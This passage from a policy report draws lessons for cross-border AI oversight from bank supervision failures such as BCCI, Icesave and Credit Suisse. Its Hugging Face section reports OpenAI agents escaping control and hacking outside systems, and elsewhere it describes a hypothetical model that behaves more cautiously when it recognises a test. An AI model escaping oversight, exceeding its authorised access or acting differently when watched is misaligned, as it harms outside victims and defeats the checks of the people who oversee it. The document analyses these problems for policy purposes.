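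The Bank of England then tentatively agreed to let BCCI split into three banks, in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. It dropped this plan after it received Price Waterhouse's draft report in June 1991. By then it also had reason to expect that Manhattan's district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, would soon charge BCCI with fraud, which would have caused a run on the bank.

Authorities in Britain, Luxembourg and elsewhere seized BCCI on 5 July 1991. By the next day, 18 countries had closed or restricted its offices, and by the end of the month 44 had closed them. BCCI still had $16 billion on its books. According to Foot's *Dirty Money*, a million people were affected. Losses ran to billions of dollars, though BCCI's records were so unreliable that Price Waterhouse could not say how far the fraud extended.

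BCCI's collapse did little harm in the United States. Its American offices owed $252 million, only about $17 million of it to outsiders. The Federal Reserve had made BCCI shrink its American business and, from March 1991, keep enough cash and easily sold assets to cover what those offices owed. This is some of the best evidence in banking for host-country conditions. But the Federal Reserve did not press for BCCI's closure worldwide, and depositors elsewhere had no such protection.

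### Two inquiries and the Bank of England's defence

Kerry and Brown's report and Bingham's came out within weeks of each other in the autumn of 1992. They agree on most of the main events but judge the Bank of England differently.

| Question | Bingham | Kerry and Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Bank of England not take charge earlier? | It relied on Luxembourg for too long and exaggerated the legal obstacles to acting | It tried to avoid responsibility for BCCI |
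| Was there a cover-up from April 1990? | No; there was no conspiracy or bad faith | Yes, though the Bank of England joined it "inadvertently" |
| Who else failed? | Price Waterhouse and Abu Dhabi should have spoken more plainly | Price Waterhouse, Abu Dhabi and American agencies, including the Federal Reserve |
| What led to the closure? | Price Waterhouse's draft report, which should not have come as a surprise | That report and Morgenthau's investigation |

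According to the government's summary of Bingham's findings in Hansard (1992), the Bank of England and the government withheld nothing. Bingham also took evidence from more than 200 witnesses, so he is a better guide than Kerry and Brown to what British officials knew and intended. But his terms of reference covered only the British authorities, and Kerry and Brown are more useful on what the Americans were not told. They report that the Bank of England refused to tell the Federal Reserve how much BCCI had lent against First American's shares, and estimate that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

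Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank of England's governor, had already defended its decisions to a parliamentary committee. He said the 1990 reports showed individual acts of fraud but not fraud throughout BCCI, and that Britain would have "rather fewer banks" if he closed every one where somebody had cheated. He also said he could not warn depositors, because a hint from the Bank of England would have been "the kiss of death". Prime Minister John Major also blamed criminals rather than regulators, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major’s Comments on BCCI* (1993).

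The governor could have warned the Federal Reserve in private, without issuing the public warning that he rightly said would have destroyed BCCI. By April 1990, the Bank of England had more than an isolated act of fraud to consider. It had known for over four years that BCCI's real head office was in London, and Price Waterhouse had just told it that nobody could say how far the fraud went. Bingham concluded that the Bank of England had not pursued the truth "with the rigour which BCCI's market reputation justified", but he declined to guess what would have happened if it had.

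Bingham's inquiry criticised the Abu Dhabi authorities for waiting nine months to tell the Bank of England about a $2.2 billion fraud, according to The Independent. Sources close to them replied that Bingham had relied on second-hand accounts of the meetings in the Gulf, and that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had distracted the authorities.

### Why the college did not act

The college could discuss BCCI but had no power to give it orders or close it. Each member could act only under its own country's law, and whoever acted first would probably have caused a run on BCCI everywhere. Britain had the most to lose from a run because it had the largest concentration of BCCI's local deposits.

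Waiting could also seem kinder to depositors. Suppose that closing a bank today would cost them $5 billion. If supervisors wait a year, there is a 50% chance that a rich shareholder will cover all the losses, and otherwise the losses will grow to $7 billion. The expected loss from waiting is $3.5 billion, so a supervisor who wants to protect current depositors will wait. But people who open accounts during that year take on part of the risk without knowing it. The Bank of England faced roughly this choice after Abu Dhabi promised its support.

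The college also depended on BCCI and Price Waterhouse for most of what it knew. It had no inspectors of its own who could follow a loan from Luxembourg to the Cayman Islands. The Federal Reserve had the same difficulty in 1990. When it asked about First American, the Luxembourg regulator said it was struggling to get the information, and the Cayman Islands regulator said it had no relevant records.

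In the college's defence, Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that the full extent of the fraud began to emerge only after Price Waterhouse took over the whole audit and the supervisors started to meet. The single auditor probably mattered more, because Price Waterhouse brought the college its main evidence and the college did little with it.

A supervisory college for an AI developer could fail in the same way. If officials from ten countries met OpenAI twice a year, they might all hear about a dangerous model and each expect the Americans to deal with it. To avoid this, they would have to agree beforehand on which authority must act, what finding would require it to, and when the others could act without it. They would also need inspectors who could check what the company told them. The company should have no say in which countries attend.

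### The four standards of July 1992

GAO had found in 1986 that several members of the Basel Committee thought it had no business setting minimum standards for supervisors, partly because this would infringe on national sovereignty. A year after BCCI closed, the Committee issued four. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), which uses an older spelling of the city's name, sets them out:

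1. *A capable home authority.* Every international bank should have a home authority that can supervise the whole group. That authority must receive information on the bank's worldwide business and check that it is reliable. It must also be able to forbid company structures that get in the way of supervision, and to stop the bank from opening offices in particular countries.
2. *Consent from both sides.* A bank needs permission from its home authority and the host authority before it opens a foreign office. If either thinks that the Concordat's usual division of work does not suit the bank, it must start talks on a different one. If it says nothing, it has accepted the usual division.
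3. *Access to information.* The home authority must be able to collect information from the bank's foreign offices, by inspection or in some other way that satisfies it.
4. *The host's power to refuse.* If a bank's supervision does not meet these standards and its home authority will not work to meet them, the host should keep the bank out. The host may let it in on restrictive terms only if it accepts responsibility for supervising the local offices itself.

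BCCI would have failed at least two of these tests. Nobody supervised the whole group, and Luxembourg had no right to the records in London. Britain would have had to refuse BCCI new offices or take on the supervision of its British business. In 1985, Bank of England examiners reported that BCCI's head office was in London. The second standard would also have forced a decision then, because silence counted as a choice under the 1992 rules.

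Host authorities already had some of this power. The 1983 revision let them bar a badly supervised bank from having offices in their countries, and a Committee paper from March of that year, published by the BIS, lists refusing a licence among a host's options. The main change was that a host now had to judge the home authority's powers and record before it let a bank in, and could no longer accept the bank while leaving its supervision to a foreign regulator that was not doing it properly.

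The United States had made a similar rule the year before, in a 1991 law that barred new foreign banks unless their home country supervised the whole group. The law also let the Federal Reserve examine any foreign bank's American office. Kerry and Brown pointed out that a country with lax rules could still meet the home-supervision condition on paper.

The standards also left a large gap in information-sharing. The Committee decided that supervisors would still have to settle most of it case by case, and asked them only to make their best efforts to cooperate on suspected fraud, even though the Bank of England's silence towards the Federal Reserve had been one of the worst failures in the BCCI case. A law journal article from that winter, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the new rules did not significantly improve international regulation. Four years later, a working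 group that included offshore financial centres made 29 recommendations to deal with the problems supervisors had met in applying the standards (Basle Committee, 1996). The Committee now lists the 1992 text as superseded.

Bingham's simpler remedy for Europe was to make every bank keep its head office in the country where it is incorporated. The EU adopted this rule in 1995.

### AI that no authority sees whole

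Bingham's remedy would not change much for AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each already have their legal home and managers in the same country. The gaps in AI supervision come more from limits on what the home authority is entitled to see, and from activities partly or wholly outside the developer's control.

The first gap is a developer's internal use of unreleased models. A company might have thousands of AI agents writing its code and running its experiments months before any customer can use them. The American reviews are voluntary and test only for hacking, and the EU's AI Act may not apply until a model goes on the market. The first of the 1992 standards would cover internal use well, because the home authority would have to know about all of the developer's work and check what it was told. The second would not, because a company that uses a model in its own offices opens nothing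 abroad that needs a host country's consent.

Hosts could still use the fourth standard indirectly, by refusing a developer's public products until its home authority could inspect the internal ones. A strict host would find that no American authority meets the first standard today, and would have to block some of the best models in the world or supervise them itself, without access to the developer. But under the 1992 text, hosts should give credit to an authority that is actively working to meet the standards. If Congress passed one of the bills for a new AI regulator, a host could reasonably wait to see how the regulator performed.

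Outside evaluators can leave a gap much like the one between BCCI's two auditors. Suppose a developer hires one firm to test a model's hacking skills, a second to test its knowledge of dangerous biology and a third to look for signs of deception. The third firm finds that the model often recognises a test and behaves more cautiously. This casts doubt on the other two firms' results, but a confidentiality agreement stops the third firm from telling them. Each firm could write an accurate report, and the developer could publish only the two reassuring ones.

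A home authority that met the first standard would collect all three reports and notice the problem. But the 1992 standards do not require auditors to report problems. Bingham recommended a legal duty for auditors to report relevant information to the supervisor, and the British government accepted this. American legislators could put the same duty on the auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire by 31 December, and could make conflicting confidentiality agreements unenforceable. They could also require a single auditor to examine the whole firm, as Price Waterhouse did from 1987.

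The 1992 standards fit less well when a developer sells its model through intermediaries. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. A software firm in Nairobi might use that service to build an app for hospitals. Anthropic knows how the model behaves in tests, Amazon knows that the Nairobi firm is a customer, and the firm knows what doctors ask the app. If the model gives dangerous advice in Swahili, the Kenyan health regulator may need information from all three to find out why.

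The second standard would help here by requiring the authorities to settle who leads. But the 1992 rules apply to offices and companies within one banking group, and Amazon and the Nairobi firm are not part of Anthropic, so the third standard would give Anthropic's home authority no right to their records. A law that covers only "AI developers" could also repeat the Ambrosiano mistake by leaving out a cloud company that runs the model for millions of people, just as banking law left out a holding company that owed hundreds of millions of dollars. Legislators could avoid this by defining the duty by what a company does with a model.

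The 1992 standards would not cover a model once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs consent to run a copy, and no company can report on all the copies. The fourth standard's fallback, in which the host supervises local offices itself, would reach only the local businesses that use the model. The home authority could still apply the first standard before publication, while the developer has the only copy.

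## Who bears the losses when harm crosses a border

A supervisor may see all of a firm's operations and still do too little, because most of the losses from a failure would fall on foreigners. Governments have rarely agreed in advance who pays for such losses. After an Icelandic bank collapsed in 2008, Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands argued for almost seven years about who should pay.

### Icesave

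Landsbanki, then one of Iceland's three big banks, took deposits over the internet under the name Icesave. It opened the accounts to British savers in 2006 and to Dutch savers in 2008, according to CMS's *European court rules in favour of Iceland over Icesave*. It operated through a branch in each country and needed no British or Dutch licence, because Iceland belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends most of the EU's single market to three non-EU countries. Its home authority in Reykjavik led supervision of its solvency, and an Icelandic fund guaranteed the first €20,887 of each saver's money. The fund held far too little to repay everyone if a large bank failed.

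On 6 October 2008, Iceland's parliament passed an emergency law, and the next day the regulator took control of Landsbanki. It moved the deposits of customers in Iceland to a new state-owned bank, where they could keep using their accounts. The Icesave deposits stayed in the failed bank. On 8 October, Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under a 2001 anti-terrorism act that also covers threats to the British economy. The freeze was a form of ring-fencing after the event, and many Icelanders resented the use of an anti-terrorism law.

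Britain and the Netherlands repaid their own savers and asked Iceland for the money. Transcend's *Court* (2013) puts the bill at €3.9 billion for 340,000 people, more than the population of Iceland. That was over 40% of Iceland's 2009 output of about €9 billion, or roughly €12,000 per inhabitant, and about 0.2% of Britain's output.

Iceland's government twice agreed to repay Britain and the Netherlands. Both times the president refused to sign the law, and voters then rejected it in a referendum. The terms put to voters in March 2010 gave Iceland until 2024 to repay, at 5.5% interest. Interest on the full amount would have been about €215 million a year, more than 2% of output, and over 90% of voters said no. By the second vote, in April 2011, Britain and the Netherlands had agreed to about 3% interest and a 2046 deadline, but about 60% still voted against.

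The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces single-market law in Iceland, took the country to the EFTA Court and lost in January 2013. The EFTA Court's *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed* (2013) accepts that the guarantee fund should have paid each saver the minimum. But the judges held that the state did not have to pay in the fund's place when nearly a whole banking system had failed, which they called an "enormous event" (quoted in *Iceland not responsible for the liabilities of its deposit insurance scheme*). They also rejected the charge of discrimination, because Iceland had moved its domestic deposits before the guarantee applied.

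Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir (2013), in *The outer reach of state obligations under deposit guarantee schemes*, use the Icesave case to examine how far a state must back its guarantee scheme. The court found that this obligation did not extend very far, at least in a crisis of that size. Central Banking's *Efta court's Icesave ruling leaves European deposit insurance in tatters* calls the ruling a Pyrrhic victory for Iceland and other small countries. Foreign savers now had less reason to trust a small country's deposit guarantee.

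Most of the money eventually came from Landsbanki itself. The emergency law had put depositors ahead of other creditors, so the bank's remaining assets went to the Icesave claims first and had covered them by January 2016. The bank's bondholders, many of them foreign, took the losses instead. In 2014 the British and Dutch authorities had also claimed up to €3.5 billion from the guarantee fund, but they settled the next year for a small fraction of that.

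A 2014 EU law repaired part of the system. If a bank with foreign branches fails, the host country's fund now pays local savers, but the home country's fund has to send it the money first, so the arrangement works only if the home fund has enough.

### Schoenmaker's trilemma

The Dutch economist Dirk Schoenmaker argues in *The financial trilemma* (2011) that governments can achieve any two of three goals, but not all three: a stable financial system, banks that operate freely across borders, and purely national control over supervision and rescues. His reason is that a government that decides alone counts only the benefits to its own country.

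Suppose a bank is about to fail. A rescue would cost 10 and prevent damage worth 16, half of it in the home country.

| | Home country | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the rescue | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Net result if the home country pays it all | −2 | +8 | +6 |
| Net result if each side pays half | +3 | +3 | +6 |

The home government will not spend 10 to gain 8, so the bank fails and the countries together are 6 worse off. Splitting the cost would solve this, but it is hard to negotiate over a weekend. Suppose four host countries would each gain 2, and the home country offers to pay 7, leaving 3 for the hosts. If three hosts pay 1 each, the fourth gains 2 without paying, so each host has a reason to hold out. If three of them do, the last would have to pay 3 for a benefit of 2 and will refuse as well.

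On 28 September 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put €11.2 billion into Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank. The deal broke down within a week, and the Dutch government bought the bank's Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. But that autumn Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to share the guarantees for another bank, Dexia, with Belgium taking 60.5%, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%. So governments can agree at short notice to share the cost of a rescue, at least when only three are involved and they know each other well.

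Every way out of the trilemma involves giving something up. The American holding company rule restricts cross-border banking a little to keep control at home. The euro countries handed much of their national control to the ECB. Britain and the Netherlands let Landsbanki in because it held an Icelandic licence, and they suffered instability as a result.

Schoenmaker's argument is weaker if someone other than a government pays. After 2008, regulators made the largest banks issue bonds that turn into shares when the bank fails, so that investors all over the world absorb the losses. If bondholders bear 7 of the 10 in the example, the home government pays only 3 for a benefit of 8, so it will go ahead.

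### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was the first real chance to try this on one of the world's most important banks. FSB standards require a crisis management group for each such bank, in which the home authority and the main hosts plan for its failure. The Swiss regulator had worked for years with American and British authorities on a plan for Credit Suisse. It would take over the parent, wipe out its shareholders and convert more than CHF 50 billion of bonds into new capital. The businesses in London and New York would stay open.

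In March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California, customers pulled their money out of Credit Suisse. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for the bank, but on 19 March they announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take it over instead.

| Who | Under the plan | In the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion |
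| Holders of CHF 16 billion of the riskiest bonds | Lose everything | Lost everything |
| Holders of the other convertible bonds | Become the new shareholders | Lost nothing |
| Swiss government | Guarantees emergency loans | Guaranteed up to CHF 100 billion of loans, and up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses |

Swiss officials said the plan could have worked but was too risky while markets were unstable. Nobody had ever converted so many bonds at once, and investors might have sold off the bonds of other banks. Customers might also have kept leaving a bank that had just been through an official rescue, whereas a takeover by UBS would give them a bank they trusted by Monday morning.

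In *2023 Bank Failures*, its review that October, the FSB concluded that the international framework was sound and that the plan had been a workable alternative. But it also found that Switzerland had no permanent system of state-backed emergency loans and had to create one by decree, and that American securities law made it harder to convert bonds that Americans held. The FSB wanted authorities to prepare more than one option and keep countries outside the core group better informed.

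The crisis management group deserves some credit, since no host country seized Credit Suisse's local assets as Britain had seized Landsbanki's. But the foreign authorities had agreed on a procedure without promising any money. Switzerland alone gave the guarantees, which came to about 14% of its annual output. It could afford them, and UBS gave them up within five months. A rescue of UBS may be harder, because its assets are now worth nearly twice Switzerland's annual output and there is no larger Swiss bank to buy it.

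The dispute over losses is also unresolved. Many holders of the riskiest bonds were abroad, and they objected that they got nothing while shareholders, who should lose their money first, got something. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off was unlawful, and the regulator and UBS appealed.

### The same sum for a safety test

Suppose an extra round of safety tests on an AI model would cost $10 million, mostly through delay, and would have a 1 in 100 chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $1.6 billion of damage, half of it abroad. The tests would be worth $16 million on average, but only $8 million to the developer's own country. A home government that counts only the effects on its own residents would not require them.

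Host countries could offer $3 million towards the test, which would cut the home country's cost to $7 million. They may be less willing to contribute than they would be for a failing bank, because everyone can see that the bank is failing, while most models they paid to test would turn out not to have the fault.

A simpler answer is to make the developer pay for whatever harm it causes. If it had to compensate every victim in full, its expected bill would be $16 million, and it would run the test without being required to. It would still run the test if it covered all the harm at home and more than a quarter of the harm abroad, because its expected bill would be above $10 million. But this assumes that foreign victims know who harmed them, can sue, and can collect. It also assumes that the developer has enough money, which no company would after a large enough disaster.

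### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents was an early test of these assumptions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and that, by Hugging Face's account, they accessed five customer datasets. Nolan's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026) reports that they also got into the systems of a customer at a second technology company.

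Other victims came to light later. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists similar attacks by OpenAI's agents on code databases, information websites and foreign governments' databases of sensitive health records. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. Some of the others may have harmed nobody outside the company, but victims cannot seek compensation for an attack they don't know about.

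Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its own models were responsible (Fortune, 2026).

| Authority | What it did |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Investigated from September, issued a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November |
| Alabama | Opened an investigation under its consumer protection law and issued a subpoena |
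| Pennsylvania and other states | Jointly demanded more openness from OpenAI |
| European Commission's AI Office | Sent OpenAI requests for information |

The Alabama case comes from *L'Alabama ouvre une enquête sur le piratage d'Hugging Face*, and the joint demand comes from *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

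The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers when the Hugging Face attack happened, and the unit that received them in August had only 36 people, according to The Next Web. OpenAI did tell the Office about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on an incident discovered later, which involved RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. The Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with OpenAI. The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

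### What California wants from OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers a whole community.

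OpenAI responds that every major AI laboratory has the same problem and that the suit singles it out. A spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The court has not yet decided the case.

Bonta wants orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, which would protect people everywhere. The state asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The penalties would be $400,000 if the judge counted each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if the judge counted each of a million misled users. California law gives this money to the state and the county. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to surrender profits. But a foreign health ministry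 whose records the agents read never paid OpenAI anything, so a refund would probably not cover its repair costs.

California attorney general Rob Bonta argues that governments and businesses should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. His argument also applies to a ministry in another country, but only California can act on it in this way. The state has a binding agreement with OpenAI from the company's 2025 restructuring that includes security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

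Private efforts have not produced a rule either. In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to prevent another attack, and OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue and instead publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). A small clinic abroad, without Hugging Face's prominence, could not expect an answer to such a request.

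### The missing rules

No international agreement determines which country's law applies when an AI system does damage abroad, or who compensates the victims. The EU has gone furthest on its own territory. Its new product liability law covers software, including AI, that goes on sale from 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from its importer or authorised representative. The law would not help Hugging Face, because it protects only individuals and because OpenAI had not put its experimental agents on the market. The Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

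A victim who wins in a European court may still have to collect in the United States, which has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign judgments. State laws often let the victim collect anyway, though they usually don't cover fines.

In one of the fuller proposals, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should be liable for dangerous models even if they had been careful, and should have to carry insurance. Because some disasters would be too big for any company to pay for, courts would award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a case. But Weil is writing about American courts, and foreign victims would need access to them.

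Two 1992 treaties on oil spills offer a model for compensating victims across borders. A tanker's owner pays for pollution up to a limit, whether or not it was at fault, and must carry insurance. Victims can sue where the damage happened, and the other member countries enforce the judgment. If the owner's share is not enough, a fund financed by companies that receive oil pays more. Frontier developers could finance a similar fund for AI harms in proportion to their revenue. But the United States stayed out of the oil treaties and relies on its own law, and it would have even more reason to stay out of an AI treaty because most of the developers are based there.

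Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and Uuk reports that several European groups want EU leaders to support it. A board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) could help governments agree on who should pay, but it would have only the money they gave it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur.

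Users abroad also have no right to continued service. When a large bank fails, the authorities try to keep its payments running, but customers outside the United States had no such protection when the US government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June. Governments could agree, for example, to give foreign hospitals and power companies 30 days to switch to another model. As with a notice rule, home authorities would want a security exception. Refunds and help with switching might be easier to agree on because they would not keep a dangerous model running.

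## Whether peer review changes what governments do

A government could promise to warn its neighbours or compensate foreign victims and then do nothing. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) try to discourage broken promises through peer review. These reviews have led many governments to correct their banking rules, but they have rarely persuaded the government of a large economy when it had a strong reason to refuse.

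### How an FSB review works

Countries that belong to the FSB agree to periodic reviews as a condition of membership. They also promise to maintain financial stability, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, and apply international standards. A *country review* examines one or two topics in a single place, such as investment funds in Brazil. A *thematic review* compares all the members on one topic. The handbook that the FSB (2017) wrote for reviewers describes the process:

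1. *Topic and team.* A committee of members chooses the topic. Three to five experts usually carry out a country review, and seven or eight a thematic one. They come from other members, and their own employers cover their costs.
2. *Questionnaire.* The government has two months to answer. The team can also ask for laws and data, and in a country review it makes a short visit.
3. *Draft.* FSB staff lead the writing. A country report runs to about 15 pages and a thematic one to about 25. The government can correct errors and add a reply.
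4. *Discussion.* The committee debates the draft, and a government under country review can attend and respond. The FSB decides by consensus, but for peer reviews this means that no single member can block what a clear majority supports.
5. *Publication.* A government may ask the FSB to delete highly market-sensitive facts, such as a weakness in its banking system. It cannot remove a passage merely because it is politically awkward.
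6. *Follow-up.* One or two years after a country review, the government reports its progress in a short note.

A country review by the Financial Stability Board (FSB) takes six to nine months, and a thematic review takes nine to twelve. If a government falls behind on the recommendations, the FSB's peer review handbook mentions no fines, but the chair can write to the government, the other members can question it at a meeting, and the FSB can publish their concerns.

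Reviewers rely heavily on what governments tell them, and governments tend to be optimistic. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) reports that in a January 2024 survey, 62% of FSB members expected their crypto-asset rules to match the FSB's framework by 2025. A thematic review in October 2025 found finished frameworks in only 11 of 28 jurisdictions (39%), according to Payment Expert's *FSB warns ‘global’ crypto oversight is still local* (2025). The survey and the review covered slightly different groups, so the comparison is rough.

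### Advice followed and advice ignored

The FSB began its peer review programme in 2010 and has since published roughly 30 country reviews. Its second review of how countries close failing banks, in 2016, was its eleventh thematic review, according to FF News. It has published about eight more thematic reviews since then.

Brazil largely carried out the recommendations that reviewers made on its investment funds in 2017, according to a later review (FSB's *Peer Review Reports*). In 2013, reviewers urged the United States to make insurance regulation more uniform, with extra federal powers where necessary, but it did less in response than Brazil did, and the states still regulate most insurance.

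When a government does what reviewers recommend, it may be acting for other reasons. A 2024 review of Switzerland recommended stronger powers for its bank regulator and a permanent system of state-backed emergency loans. The Swiss government supported both, but the collapse of Credit Suisse a year earlier had given it a much stronger motive than the review did.

The failure most relevant to AI involved information sharing. In 2015, reviewers found that laws in many countries kept authorities from getting full records of trades in derivatives, the contracts that spread losses between banks in 2008. They recommended that governments remove the main barriers by June 2018. Seven years after that deadline, the FSB still listed legal barriers to sharing the records, especially between countries. Governments that wanted AI regulators to exchange incident reports would probably have to change similar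 secrecy laws, and a peer review might not be enough to make them do it.

The FSB's 2017 handbook ruled out grades, but its thematic review of public backstops, published on 9 October 2026, gave them. Public backstops are the government or central bank money that keeps a failing bank running while officials reorganise it. Only four of 19 jurisdictions, the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong, fully met the standard, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026).

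Mainland China's overall grade was "materially non-compliant". Its deposit insurance fund and financial stability fund were both smaller than planned, and officials had not finished the procedures for the central bank to lend to the deposit insurance fund. China did better on recovering public losses afterwards. The EU also received a failing grade (Wood (2026), in *Q&A*). Governments may find a grade harder to ignore than a paragraph of recommendations because newspapers can report it more easily, but it is too early to know whether China or the EU will respond.

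### The Basel Committee's grades

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has graded its members' banking rules against its own standards as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Assessors from other countries review the rules in detail and use data from banks to estimate how much each difference from the standards matters.

Suppose a bank has €9 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 9%. If its government uses a more lenient formula that counts those assets as €90 billion, the bank will report 10% without raising any capital. The assessors would treat that as a serious difference, but they would care much less about a formula that changed the ratio by a hundredth of a percentage point.

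A country can improve its grade by amending its rules before the assessors' cut-off date. China, Switzerland and Brazil all did this in 2013 and were graded compliant. These amendments are the best evidence that peer review works. The officials who wrote the rules could often fix the problem themselves, their counterparts had shown them exactly what was wrong, and they had a deadline. Many of the changes were technical, though, and cost local banks little.

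The December 2014 grades were a harder test of peer review. The United States was graded largely compliant overall, but its rules on securitisation (bundling loans into bonds) were among its weak spots, partly because after the 2008 crisis Congress had barred regulators from relying on credit ratings.

The assessors graded the EU materially non-compliant overall. Of the 14 parts of its rules that they graded, eight were compliant and four largely compliant. The part on banks' own models of credit risk was materially non-compliant. The part on the risk that a trading partner fails to pay was non-compliant, mainly because the EU let banks ignore part of that risk in derivatives trades with many companies, pension funds and governments.

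The bad grade did the EU very little harm. New York and London did not shut out French or German banks. The EU kept the derivatives exemption. It also kept a capital discount on loans to small businesses, which the assessors had criticised, and extended it to larger loans in 2019. Under the ordinary 8% rule, a bank needs €80,000 of capital for a €1 million loan with a 100% risk weight. The EU multiplies this by 0.7619, reducing it to about €61,000. European politicians cared more about getting banks to lend to small firms than about a grade from Basel.

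Britain has received milder criticism. In December 2025 the Basel Committee found it largely compliant with two later standards, on stable funding and on how much a bank can lend to a single borrower (Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025)). The Committee has now begun to assess the last part of Basel III.

These assessments cover the text of the rules and reveal little about how well anybody enforces them. The International Monetary Fund and World Bank run a separate programme that also grades the quality of supervision. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk*, compared those grades with the soundness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They found no reliable link between a country's overall grade and its banks' Z-scores, the measure of distance from failure that Beck and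 colleagues also used. That doesn't prove that good supervision is useless, because the assessors may have graded the wrong things or been too generous to some countries. But a government could reasonably ask for better evidence before relying on another country's grade.

### The delay to Basel III

In December 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III, which limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. It also changes the treatment of market risk, the risk of losses on bonds, shares and other traded assets. Governments were supposed to apply these rules from January 2022, but the Committee postponed the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The three largest Western banking centres all missed the later date.

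| | Timing | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Regulators abandoned a 2023 proposal and published a new one in March 2026 | The first would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%; the second would lower them slightly |
| European Union | Most rules took effect in January 2025; the EU has twice postponed those on market risk, to January 2027 | It keeps the small-business discount and the derivatives exemption, and gives banks temporary relief on some mortgages and company loans |
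| United Kingdom | Most rules take effect in January 2027; those on banks' own models of market risk follow in January 2028 | It drops the small-business discount but offsets this elsewhere in the capital requirement |

When American regulators fell behind on Basel III, European and British officials postponed their own market-risk rules so that their banks would not be at a disadvantage. This was the opposite of the "race to the top" that the FSB, in its handbook, hopes peer review will produce. Smaller countries that had met the deadline could complain but could not make the United States act. Counting the countries that have finished can overstate progress, because a few that have not finished hold a large share of the world's bank assets.

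The G20 noticed the wider problem and, under South Africa's presidency, asked the FSB to review how it monitors its members. Randal Quarles, a former head of the FSB and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, led the review. The FSB's interim report in October 2025 found a "worrisome slowdown". Members had carried out most of the reforms they agreed to soon after 2008 but far fewer of the later ones, perhaps because memories of the crisis had faded. By the time every country applies Basel III, nearly 20 years will have passed since work on it began.

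Much of the better news in the interim report was reported by governments about themselves. For example, all but three members had reported that their supervisors exchanged information properly. The report did not explain the slowdown. The FSB (2026) said in its annual report that the next phase would look for the root causes and ways to improve monitoring. A further report came out in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について* (2026).

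If AI follows the same pattern, governments will be most willing to accept outside checks in the first year or two after a serious accident. Supporters of peer review would benefit from having a procedure ready before then.

### Public lists of countries that fall short

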